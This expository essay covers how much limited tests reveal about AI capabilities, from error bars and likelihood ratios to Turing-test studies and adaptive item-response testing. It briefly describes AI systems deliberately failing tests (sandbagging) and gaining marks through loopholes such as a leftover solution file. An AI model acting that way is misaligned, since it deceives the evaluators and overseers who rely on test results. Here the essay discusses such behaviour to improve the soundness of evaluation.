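# How much a limited test can reveal about what an AI system can do

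## What counts as evidence of capability

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do, such as repair a faulty program or answer graduate-level chemistry questions. The evaluator is the person, organisation or model that runs the test and draws the conclusion. The test consists of items, each a single question or task, and in the simplest case each answer is either right or wrong. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which are programs that have learned from huge quantities of text to produce more of it, and that now also write code, operate other software and work through long tasks. Developers run these tests to compare models. Governments and businesses want them in order to judge what a model is good for and whether it could help someone do serious harm.

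The tests are often small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists several prominent ones: FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) has about 300 problems, SWE-bench Verified (software repair) has 500, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) has 75, and a school mathematics contest that developers often cite has 15. Good test items are expensive to produce. One set of 510 contracts, annotated by law students and experienced attorneys, cost an estimated $2 million. The evaluator therefore has a few dozen or a few hundred answers from which to draw conclusions about everything the system could do in that field.

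### Capability and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, the use of that ability on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with a false-belief test, which checks whether a child understands that other people can believe untrue things. A child may fail the test because she did not understand the wording. Similarly, a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer such a test in the right format and still give the correct completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

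Capability here means what a system can do under the best conditions anyone could give it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) define a model as able to do something if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed at it when it "tried". Trying in this sense requires no intentions. A model's output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the phrasing changes. Suppose a user tells a model to reply 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add, since the model would also reply 57 to 24 + 34.

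Harding and Sharadin's running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room he could fail despite having the skill. He could also get every vase right without the skill, because he has seen them all before and remembers the labels. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that GPT-4 had similarly largely memorised a standard dataset for causal reasoning. They also cite BERT, an earlier language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words, and its performance dropped on items where those rules gave the wrong answer.

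A raw score is a poor measure of capability because it also depends on the choice of test items. The same system will score higher on easier items, but *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that an estimate of its capability shouldn't change.

A test score can misrepresent a system's capability because of the sample, the elicitation or the scoring. A sample of thirty items may happen to suit the system unusually well or badly. Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a system's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing budget, repeated tries or further training. Too little of it makes a capable system look incapable. Scoring goes wrong when the marking program does not recognise the form of a correct answer, or when the system gets the marks without doing the task, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment.

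NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network run by nine countries and the European Union, addresses all of these problems. It advises evaluators to calculate beforehand how many items they need. They should try out prompts and settings on one part of the test, typically 70 to 80% of the items, and report the score only from the remaining 20 to 30%, because otherwise they may tune the prompts to the quirks of particular questions and overestimate the model. It also advises them to read transcripts (the full records of what the system did) and, if an AI model marks the answers, to check its marking against human marking. Using items for tuning leaves fewer for the final score, which makes the score less precise. If 125 of 500 items remain, the margin of error is twice what all 500 would have given. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and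 notes that a very large test can use a smaller share for tuning.

### How far one answer moves the odds

Suppose a strong system passes a certain test item 90% of the time and a weak one passes it 30% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't know which one she is testing sees it pass. A pass is three times as probable from the strong system (0.9 / 0.3), so she should multiply her odds that it is the strong one by 3. If it fails instead, she should multiply those odds by 1/7 (0.1 / 0.7). This multiplier is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another.

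If she began with a 10% chance that the system is strong (odds of 1 to 9), one pass would raise the odds to 1 to 3, or 25%. One failure would instead lower them to 1 to 63, or under 2%. If the items are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Eight passes and two failures on ten such items give a combined ratio of 3⁸/7², or about 134, which brings her odds to about 15 to 1 in favour of the strong system.

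All this assumes that the system tries. If the strong system tries only half the time and otherwise fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, it passes 45% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a failure by about 0.8, so a failure is now nearly uninformative. A bad prompt that derails the strong system half the time has the same effect, even though those failures are unintentional.

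Scoring errors have a less uniform effect. If the judge wrongly accepts one in ten incorrect answers, a pass multiplies the odds by about 2.5 instead of 3. A failure still multiplies them by 1/7, because the judge's leniency reduces the failures of both systems by the same proportion. If the judge instead wrongly rejects one in ten correct answers, a pass still multiplies the odds by 3, but a failure multiplies them by about 1/4 instead of 1/7. An evaluator who knows which kind of error the judge makes can therefore tell whether passes or failures have become weaker evidence.

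The likelihood ratio also depends on which hypotheses the evaluator compares. A pass is good evidence that a system is strong rather than weak. But if a strong system passes 90% of the time and one that has memorised the answers always passes, each pass slightly favours memorisation, and ten straight passes favour it by nearly 3 to 1. More items of the same kind won't solve this problem. The evaluator needs an item on which the two systems would behave differently, such as a new one whose answer hasn't been memorised.

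### The error bar on a score

A system that gets 24 of 30 items right scores 80%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a very large imaginary pool of similar ones, and the score as an estimate of how the system would do on the whole pool. The standard error, roughly how far such an estimate typically is from the true rate, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of items. Here it is 7.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about 14 points, so the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 66% to 94%. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving the interval takes four times as many items.

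Comparing two systems is harder, since both scores wobble. Say the evaluator wants to detect a gap of 3 points near 80%. She accepts a 5% chance of announcing a gap that isn't there, and wants an 80% chance of noticing one that is. The normal curve turns those two requirements into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84, and each system must then answer

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.03² ≈ 2,800

independent items. None of the benchmarks mentioned above comes close.

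She needs far fewer items if she gives both systems the same ones. Some questions are hard for every system, and subtracting one system's result from the other's on each question cancels much of that shared difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on many tests the variance of the paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score. With separate sets of items, it would be the sum of both models' variances, so sharing items halves the requirement, to about 1,400. Miller gets 969 for a similar 3-point example, but he assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models and finely graded scores without random variation, and pass/fail tests are noisier than that.

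Some of the remaining noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. Averaging several answers per question removes much of this noise. Wang calculates that for models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a gap must reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the evaluator ignores the pairing. The threshold falls to 8 points if she uses the pairing, and to 2 to 4 points if she also averages.

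Averaging does not remove the luck of which questions are on the test, and whether that matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these exact questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar ones. Claims about capability are nearly always about generalized accuracy, which needs a wider confidence interval. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

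These calculations also assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has about 9,600 questions on only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions at once. When Miller allowed for this, using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled. One would expect an error that large from a ninth as many independent questions, so the 9,600 questions gave about as much precision as a thousand independent ones. Such underestimates seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40 to 60% too small.

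The usual formula is unreliable for small samples. It relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT in the title of the paper by Bowyer and colleagues), by which averages of many independent results follow a normal curve, and thirty results may be too few. If a system gets 30 out of 30, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the evaluator knew for certain that the system never fails. At 29 out of 30, the interval extends to an impossible 103%. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with known success rates and found that with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items.

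Their remedy is easy to apply. The Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, gives 89% to 100% for a perfect score on 30 items, and 63% to 90% for the score of 24 out of 30 above. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely does about as well. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise finds that the Wilson interval and a Bayesian relative, the Jeffreys interval, work best on small pass/fail samples. These findings are consistent with Miller, who asks for a large number of questions before anyone applies his formulas. It is less clear how many questions are enough. Bowyer and colleagues say a few hundred in their title but decline to set an exact threshold.

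An interval around a test score accounts only for sampling error, whatever method is used to calculate it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains that reading "passed 430 of 500 questions" as strong reasoning ability requires a further inference, from the kind of question on the test to other wordings, other formats and actual use. Adding more questions of the same kind does not support that inference.

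### Bits per answer

A pass/fail mark has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. A set of n marks therefore carries at most n bits, whatever statistics the evaluator applies to them. An evaluator needs log₂ 16 = 4 bits to identify one of 16 equally likely ability levels. Four questions could be enough if the answers are perfectly reliable and each one rules out half of the remaining levels.

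Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, set out the general rule. With M equally likely hypotheses, and answers that carry I bits about which one is true, the chance of choosing wrongly is at least

1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M.

In words: to be right most of the time, the answers must supply nearly all the information that was missing at the start.

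Real answers are noisy. Suppose each item amounts to asking whether the system's ability lies above some line, and the mark is correct only 75% of the time. The errors put back an uncertainty of

H(0.25) = −0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.81 bits,

which leaves at most 0.19 bits per answer. Four bits at 0.19 each takes at least 22 answers. An evaluator who can live with naming the wrong level one time in twenty still needs 19, by the exact form of the inequality. Choosing each item in the light of earlier answers, as adaptive tests do with the help of a measure called Fisher information, may bring her closer to the limit but does not lower it: Scarlett and Cevher show that the same bound on information holds when the questioner adapts.

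These are minimum figures, and most tests fall well short of them. An item gives a full bit only if the evaluator has no idea beforehand whether the system will pass. The item with pass rates of 90% and 30% gives about 0.3 bits to an evaluator who starts at even odds. On a saturated test, where the best systems get nearly everything right, she might already expect a pass with 99% probability, and the result would then give her at most 0.08 bits. The limit applies only to the pass-or-fail mark. A transcript of the system's messages, visible reasoning and tool use can give far more than one bit to an evaluator able to read it.

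### Floors and ceilings

A floor is a level of capability that the system is known to reach, and a ceiling is a level that it is known not to exceed. Success establishes a floor more readily than failure establishes a ceiling. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, and lacks it only if no such set exists. An evaluator can therefore show that a model has a capability by finding one such set. Showing that the model lacks it requires the evaluator to rule out every prompt, tool and budget, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

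Measured by likelihood ratio, success on a hard task can be much stronger evidence of capability than failure is of incapability. Suppose an incapable system completes the task by luck once in a thousand tries, and a capable one completes it half the time under the test conditions. A success then multiplies the odds that the system is capable by 500, while a failure only roughly halves them. This is because a capable system can fail at a long, difficult task in many ways, but an incapable one has very few ways to succeed. The difference shrinks when guessing is easy. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a pure guesser is right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer multiplies the odds that the system is capable rather than guessing by at most 4.

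A success on a test establishes a minimum level of capability only if it was scored correctly, did not come from memorisation or a loophole, and is too improbable to be luck. How often the system must succeed depends on what is at stake. Harding and Sharadin generally ask for reliability but allow that a single instance of a harmful capability may be cause for concern. The minimum applies only to the range of tasks tested.

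To set an upper limit on what a system can do, an evaluator must assume more than she would for a lower limit: that the system was trying, that her prompts, tools and budget were close to the best available, that she allowed enough attempts, and that the scoring would have recognised a success. Repeating the test helps with only some of these assumptions. If a capable system would succeed at the hard task about half the time, ten independent failures would cut the odds that this system is capable by a factor of about a thousand. But if all ten attempts failed because they used the same badly worded prompt, the tenth failure adds almost nothing to the first, and she would learn more by changing the prompt than by trying an eleventh time.

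## A one-minute conversation and the machine that looks up its answers

The best-known attempt to judge a machine from a short interaction is the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. It began as a three-person game, which Proudfoot describes in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

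*Who are you?* (2026) points out that the two figures people associate with Turing's test, five minutes and 70%, come from a separate prediction about machines of around the year 2000 and were never the test's pass mark. Turing expected that by then an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions, compared with 50% from guessing.

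### A table of every possible conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine with no intelligence at all could pass such a test. He first made the test as strong as he could. Human judges are easy to fool, so he assumed an exact definition of a sensible reply. A machine might also pass by luck, so he required that it be able to reply sensibly to anything an interrogator might type, even if no one ever typed it.

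A person can type only a limited amount in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers with a very large grant who take each thing the interrogator might type first and write down the reply that Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would give. They then do the same for everything the interrogator might type next, and so on until the hour is up. The machine follows the branch of the resulting tree that matches the interrogator's words and prints the reply stored there. It would converse as well as Aunt Bertha does, but Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster" and attributes all the intelligence to the programmers.

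Block knew how big this machine would be. He started with an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, then supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour of conversation contains about 100 sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But he argued that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable exception refutes a definition.

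The objection has less force for someone who only wants to know what a system can do. Harding and Sharadin's Kevin recognised the vases he had seen before, so a new vase would expose him. Block's machine has a stored reply to anything that could be said within its hour, so no question in that time can expose it. It arguably can converse for an hour, whether or not it is intelligent. But a real system that relied on stored replies would have a vastly shorter list, and an evaluator would want to know whether a few conversations can rule out such reliance.

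### From a sample of conversations to all of them

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber grants that Block's lookup machine is logically possible, but argues that a short test can rule it out with a very small chance of error, given a weak assumption about physics. He made the argument first in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006) and at greater length in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He models the test on the interactive proof, in which a questioner asks random questions to become convinced of something she could not check directly.

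Shieber first has to get from the conversations that took place to the ones that didn't. He compares this to a dartboard painted black except for one red region. If someone throws 100 darts at random and 75 land in the red, the red region very probably covers more than half the board. In the same way, suppose an evaluator draws k conversations at random from all the possible ones. She counts a system as generally able to converse if it would reply sensibly in more than half of them all, and she passes it if it replies sensibly in more than three quarters of her sample. A system that falls short of half will then pass with a probability below

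e^(−ck), where c = (0.75 − 0.5)² / (2 × (1 − 0.5)) = 0.0625.

Each further conversation lowers this limit by about 6%. The limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. For 300, both of Shieber's papers give 1 in 10¹⁰, but the formula gives e^(−18.75), or about 7 in 10⁹. Shieber remarks that one could test all of humanity at his rate and expect no false positives. The corrected figure would allow for several dozen among the roughly 6.6 billion people alive in 2006.

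The slip doesn't weaken his argument, because the formula is a loose upper limit. A sharper bound of the same kind puts the probability for 300 conversations below 1 in 10¹⁷. Even a small sample is fairly reliable. A system that replies sensibly in exactly half of all conversations will do so in 15 or more out of 20 only about 2% of the time.

All these figures assume that conversations are drawn at random, but human interrogators choose their questions deliberately. Shieber notes that his formula treats the draws as independent and every conversation as equally likely, and that a judge who builds on earlier answers could in theory do much better. A judge could also do much worse, because people tend to ask the same few things, and a program prepared for those will look more capable than it is. In the extreme case, which Shieber calls the "cooked demo", the questioner keeps to subjects that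 she knows the program handles well. Anyone who reads the transcript afterwards sees a sensible conversation and can't tell how she chose the questions.

The conversations also have to be separate. Shieber gives a six-line program that can pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Each judge gets sensible replies, but the program contributes nothing to them. Block makes the same point with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at the same time by copying each one's moves against the other.

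### How large the table would have to be

The other half of Shieber's argument is about storage. He uses Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, which is low because so much of any sentence is predictable. Each additional character therefore doubles the number of messages an interrogator might plausibly send. At 670 characters there are more than 10²⁰⁰ such messages, and a complete table would need a reply to each. The sampling argument requires the table to cover only half of them, but that reduces its size no more than shortening the messages by one character would.

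Shieber estimates how large a table the universe could hold. He takes the smallest volume in which physics might allow a bit to exist, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, and calculates that the accessible universe has room for at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. A table covering conversations of about 670 characters, or roughly 140 words, would exceed that limit, and at 200 words a minute those words take less than a minute to say. The result does not depend much on the physics assumed. A stricter limit, based on surface area instead of volume, allows only about 10¹²⁰ bits and lowers the length to some 80 words. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the length would rise to 800 words, or four minutes of speech.

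The test has to be slightly longer than Shieber says. The programmers need just one reply at each point, so only the interrogator's words make the tree branch, and all 140 words must be hers. If the machine says as much as she does, the conversation takes nearly a minute and a half.

Real machines are so much smaller than the universe that this hardly matters. A complete table of replies would fill a store of 10²⁰ bits, or more than twelve million terabytes, after 66 characters of input, about 13 words. The language model Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training. At 16 bits each, they come to about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, enough for a table covering some 43 characters, or nine words. Several minutes into an open-ended conversation, such a model can't be looking up its replies in a complete table.

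The storage argument works only if the judge could have asked anything. A program that has to handle just the conversations that actually occur needs to store only those, which takes very little space. So the argument has the same weakness as the sampling argument, because a small table is enough if the judge sticks to the usual questions.

### Smaller than a table

Shieber says that he has defeated Block's argument but has not proved that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. There are many possibilities between a complete table and a general understanding. For example, a table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers has about 10²⁰ entries, while the method that children learn at school fits on a page and also works for eleven digits. But a program that stored the most common sums, applied a crude rule to some of the others and got the rest wrong would also be far smaller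 than the table. A system's small size therefore shows that it does something other than recall every case, but not how general its method is.

Block anticipated this objection. His programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, and add some tricks from ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out key words and turned the user's sentences into questions. The machine would not need to be perfect, since people misread things, get bored and ramble. Block admits that these measures only postpone the point at which the table becomes impossibly large, but he thinks they might postpone it beyond the length of a realistic test. He adds that human brains may also only postpone a combinatorial explosion, so they might not meet a requirement that intelligent systems avoid it altogether.

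Block also describes a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in her body. This computer may not need storage that grows exponentially, but Block still thinks it isn't intelligent. This case is harder for Shieber than the table, though it relies on an intuition that many people won't share. Shieber reports that Block later felt he had gone too far with a similar claim about a robot that works by simulating someone's psychology.

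The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also focuses on resources in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He argues that some finite table could pass any test of fixed length, so a person who says that no program could pass must mean that no program of feasible size and speed could. He cares about whether the resources needed grow polynomially or exponentially as conversations get longer. This criterion is cleaner than "not a table", but it describes growth over ever longer tests, and an evaluator typically sees one or two lengths.

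Others deny that Block's machine is a counterexample. Drew McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), points out that an automatic procedure could in principle convert a working computer model of a mind into an equivalent table, so programmers would not have to act out every reply. Anyone who would grant mental states to the model should then hesitate to deny them to the table. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine does lack intelligence, but because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings.

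### Language models in a five-minute test

Machines much smaller than Block's have begun to pass. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had people talk for five minutes to either a human or a program. The judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22%. They recognized real humans only 67% of the time, which shows how much of the error came from the judges. *Who are you?* describes a much larger game, in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a single partner. They identified the partner correctly in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against a bot.

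An interrogator who questions one witness at a time can be too suspicious or too trusting. Turing's three-party design prevents this because the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used that design with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side, could write for up to five minutes, and then chose the witness she thought was human.

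Jones and Bergen told all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some background information. In the "persona" condition, they also told the models to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine over the real human.

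| AI witness | Students | Online participants | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 254 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 247 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 125 |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games overall, so interrogators picked it as the human well over twice as often as they picked the actual person. Turing's prediction that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time was less demanding than Jones and Bergen's 50% standard. Even when GPT-4.5 and Llama played without the persona, interrogators were right only 64% and 62% of the time, which met Turing's prediction.

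Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. That standard is easier to meet in a small study, where even a large difference may not be significant. Llama won 45% of its 108 games with the students, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. ELIZA's poor results do show that the interrogators could spot some machines, and the problem doesn't affect GPT-4.5's result, which was significantly above 50% in both groups. It is more serious for *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which reports a pass in Finnish based on an experiment that 36 people completed. With 36 verdicts, judges could identify the human 23 times (64%) without doing significantly better than chance.

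Judges still could not reliably tell the language models from people when they had more than five minutes. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations and nearly three times as many messages. GPT-5, used because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games, Llama won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%.

The interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so their questions were far from a random sample of possible conversations. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. In explaining their choices, they mostly cited style and the flow of the conversation. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

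These results show that, with a suitable prompt, GPT-4.5 can at least pass for a person in a short chat with a layperson. They reveal little about most other capabilities. GPT-4o won 21% of the time and ELIZA 23%, although GPT-4o can write programs and answer questions on almost any subject and ELIZA can only rearrange sentences. The likelihood ratio for a win between the two is about 0.9, so a win is practically no evidence about which one is talking. Knowledge could even make a witness seem less human, since one of the more reliable signs of a human was not knowing something that an AI would know.

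The failures are no better as evidence of what a model cannot do. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without the persona and 73% with it. Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that takes. An evaluator who had tried only the plain prompt might well have reported that GPT-4.5 could not appear human.

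The transcripts also contained more evidence than the interrogators used. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute experiment. The human interrogators had judged 55% of these pairs correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 78% correctly, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, 89%. Some of that advantage may come from training, because the best language-model judges were newer than the witnesses and may have been trained on text from them.

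When the witness had a persona, Claude's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% and the humans' fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in the wording, was about as accurate with or without the persona. But it identified ELIZA, which doesn't write like a modern language model, only 59% of the time, while Claude did so every time.

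## An adaptive test of about forty questions

The judges in the Turing tests mostly made small talk, which revealed little about the witness. An evaluator can do better if she knows in advance how hard each question is and how well it separates strong systems from weak ones. She can then choose each question based on the answers so far, as an examiner does in an oral exam. Computerised adaptive tests have long worked this way for people, including candidates for nursing and medical licences. Researchers now use them on language models, often asking about forty questions from a bank of thousands.

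These tests use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the chance of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The earlier calculation of likelihood ratios used assumed pass rates of 90% for a strong system and 30% for a weak one. IRT estimates these rates from earlier test-takers' results.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) began in education, where examiners needed to compare pupils who had taken tests of different difficulty. In 1952 the psychometrician Frederic Lord published a theory that placed pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. The mathematician Georg Rasch published a simpler model in 1960, and in 1968 the statistician Allan Birnbaum set out the logistic formulas that most testers use today.

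In Rasch's one-parameter model, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

where θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Only the gap between them matters. If they are equal, the item is a coin flip. A test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty passes 73% of the time, and one three units above passes 95% of the time.

The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a:

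P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of success rises around the item's difficulty. If a = 2, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time, and a test-taker one unit below passes 12% of the time. If a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item separates them poorly. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so testers usually set the average ability of some reference group to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

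On a multiple-choice test, even a very weak test-taker gets some items right. The three-parameter model allows for this with a minimum chance of success, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

With c = 0.25, a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes 62.5% of the time, halfway between 25% and 100%. Psychometricians often call c the guessing parameter, but *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns against taking that name literally for language models, whose unexpected successes may come from memorisation or from a preference for certain answer options.

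Before anyone can use these formulas, someone has to calibrate the items by giving them all to many test-takers and finding the values of a, b and c that best fit the results. This takes a lot of work, but the same values can then be used for every later test-taker, who needs to answer only a few of the items.

### Estimating ability from a pattern of answers

Suppose a system takes three items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a discrimination of 1. It passes the two easier items and fails the hardest. For any ability θ, the probability of this pattern is the product of the chances of passing the first item, passing the second and failing the third. This probability is 0.27 for an ability of 0, 0.33 for 0.8 and 0.23 for 2. It peaks at an ability of about 0.8, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

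In Rasch's model, passing any two of these three items would give the same estimate. In the two-parameter model, each pass counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. So among systems that have answered the same items, a pass on a hard item raises the estimate more than a pass on an easy one only if the hard item discriminates better. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Li and colleagues found two AI systems that both scored 83.3% but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The system with the higher estimate had done better on the harder items, which were also more discriminating.

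If the system had passed all three items, the maximum-likelihood estimate would be infinite. Testers avoid this by starting from a prior, usually a normal curve of abilities centred on 0. The most probable ability after three passes is then about 0.9. The prior moves every estimate towards the average, but it has less effect as the number of answers grows.

### How much an answer narrows the estimate

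Fisher information measures how much one answer is expected to narrow the estimate of ability. It depends on how quickly the chance of success changes with ability, and on how much chance there is in the answer. As Newsom (2025) sets out, the information from a pass/fail item is

I = (P′)² / (P(1 − P)),

where P′ is the slope of the curve at the test-taker's ability and P(1 − P) is the variance of the answer. In the two-parameter model the slope is P′ = aP(1 − P). Squaring it and dividing by the variance gives

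I = a²P(1 − P).

This is greatest when P is one half, where it equals a²/4. The best item is therefore one the system is equally likely to pass or fail.

If the answers are independent, their information adds, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.3 therefore requires 1/0.3², or about 11.1, units of information. Perfectly matched items with a discrimination of 1 supply 0.25 units each, so the evaluator needs 45 of them. The table gives the number for other kinds of items.

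| Items | Chance of passing | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, matched | 50% | 0.25 | 45 |
| a = 1, one unit too easy | 73% | 0.20 | 57 |
| a = 1, three units too easy | 95% | 0.045 | 246 |
| a = 1, matched, with c = 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.15 | 75 |
| a = 2, matched | 50% | 1.00 | 12 |
| a = 2, three units too easy | 99.8% | 0.01 | 1,127 |

Being one unit off target loses little information. Items three units too easy, as on a saturated test, carry about a fifth as much information as matched ones, so the evaluator needs more than five times as many. Doubling the discrimination of matched items cuts the number needed to a quarter, because information grows with the square of discrimination. But a highly discriminating item is useful only near its own difficulty. Once the gap between an item's difficulty and the system's ability exceeds about 1.7 units, an item with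 a discrimination of 2 gives less information than one with a discrimination of 1, so the best items for one system may be nearly useless for another.

An estimate with a standard error of 0.3 isn't very precise. Its 95% interval extends about 0.6 on either side, and two systems each measured with this standard error must differ by more than 0.8, most of a standard deviation in the reference group, for the difference to be statistically significant.

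### The procedure

An evaluator can't match items to a system's ability before she knows what it is. An adaptive test gets round this by improving the match as it goes along. ATLAS, the system that Li and colleagues built, works as follows:

1. The program assumes an ability of 0 and gives the item whose difficulty is closest to that.
2. It marks the answer and estimates the ability again from all the answers so far.
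3. It adds up the information from the items used and calculates the standard error.
4. It stops if the standard error has reached the target and the system has answered at least 30 items. It also stops at 500 items whatever the standard error.
5. Otherwise it calculates how informative each unused item would be at the new estimate, picks one at random from the best five, and returns to step 2.

The random choice keeps the same few items from turning up in every test. The minimum of 30 protects against stopping after a lucky run.

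The estimate moves quickly at first. With a standard normal prior and matched items of discrimination 1, passing the first item raises the most probable ability from 0 to 0.40. Passing a second item, of difficulty 0.40, raises it to 0.74, and failing a third, of difficulty 0.74, lowers it to 0.45. By the fortieth item, one answer moves the estimate by less than 0.05.

A medical test came close to these textbook numbers. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese exam for medical undergraduates. The questions had been calibrated with data from more than 40,000 students, and their average discrimination was 1.01. Thirty-eight language models answered all the questions and also took an adaptive test that stopped at a standard error of 0.316. With questions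 matched to a model's ability and a discrimination of 1, a test would reach that error after 40 questions. The models needed 37 on average.

The number of questions needed varied a lot between models. Those whose ability was close to the bank's average difficulty needed only about 23, because the program could choose the most discriminating of many well-matched questions. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model, needed 73. Its estimated ability was 2.25 and the hardest question in the bank had a difficulty of 1.44, so every question was too easy for it.

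Most of the reduction to 37 questions, 1.3% of the bank, comes from accepting a standard error of 0.316, when the complete bank would have given a much smaller one. In a simulation by Zheng and colleagues, the adaptive test reached the target after 58 questions on average, and a test of randomly drawn questions reached it after 89, so adaptive selection cut the number of questions by about a third.

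The paper also reports that the short test ranked all 38 models in the same order as the complete bank, which is hard to believe. On the complete bank, o1 and Gemini Pro were 0.01 apart, and many other pairs were nearly as close. Each model's score on the short test has a standard error of about 0.3, so the test should put o1 and Gemini Pro in the right order only slightly more than half the time.

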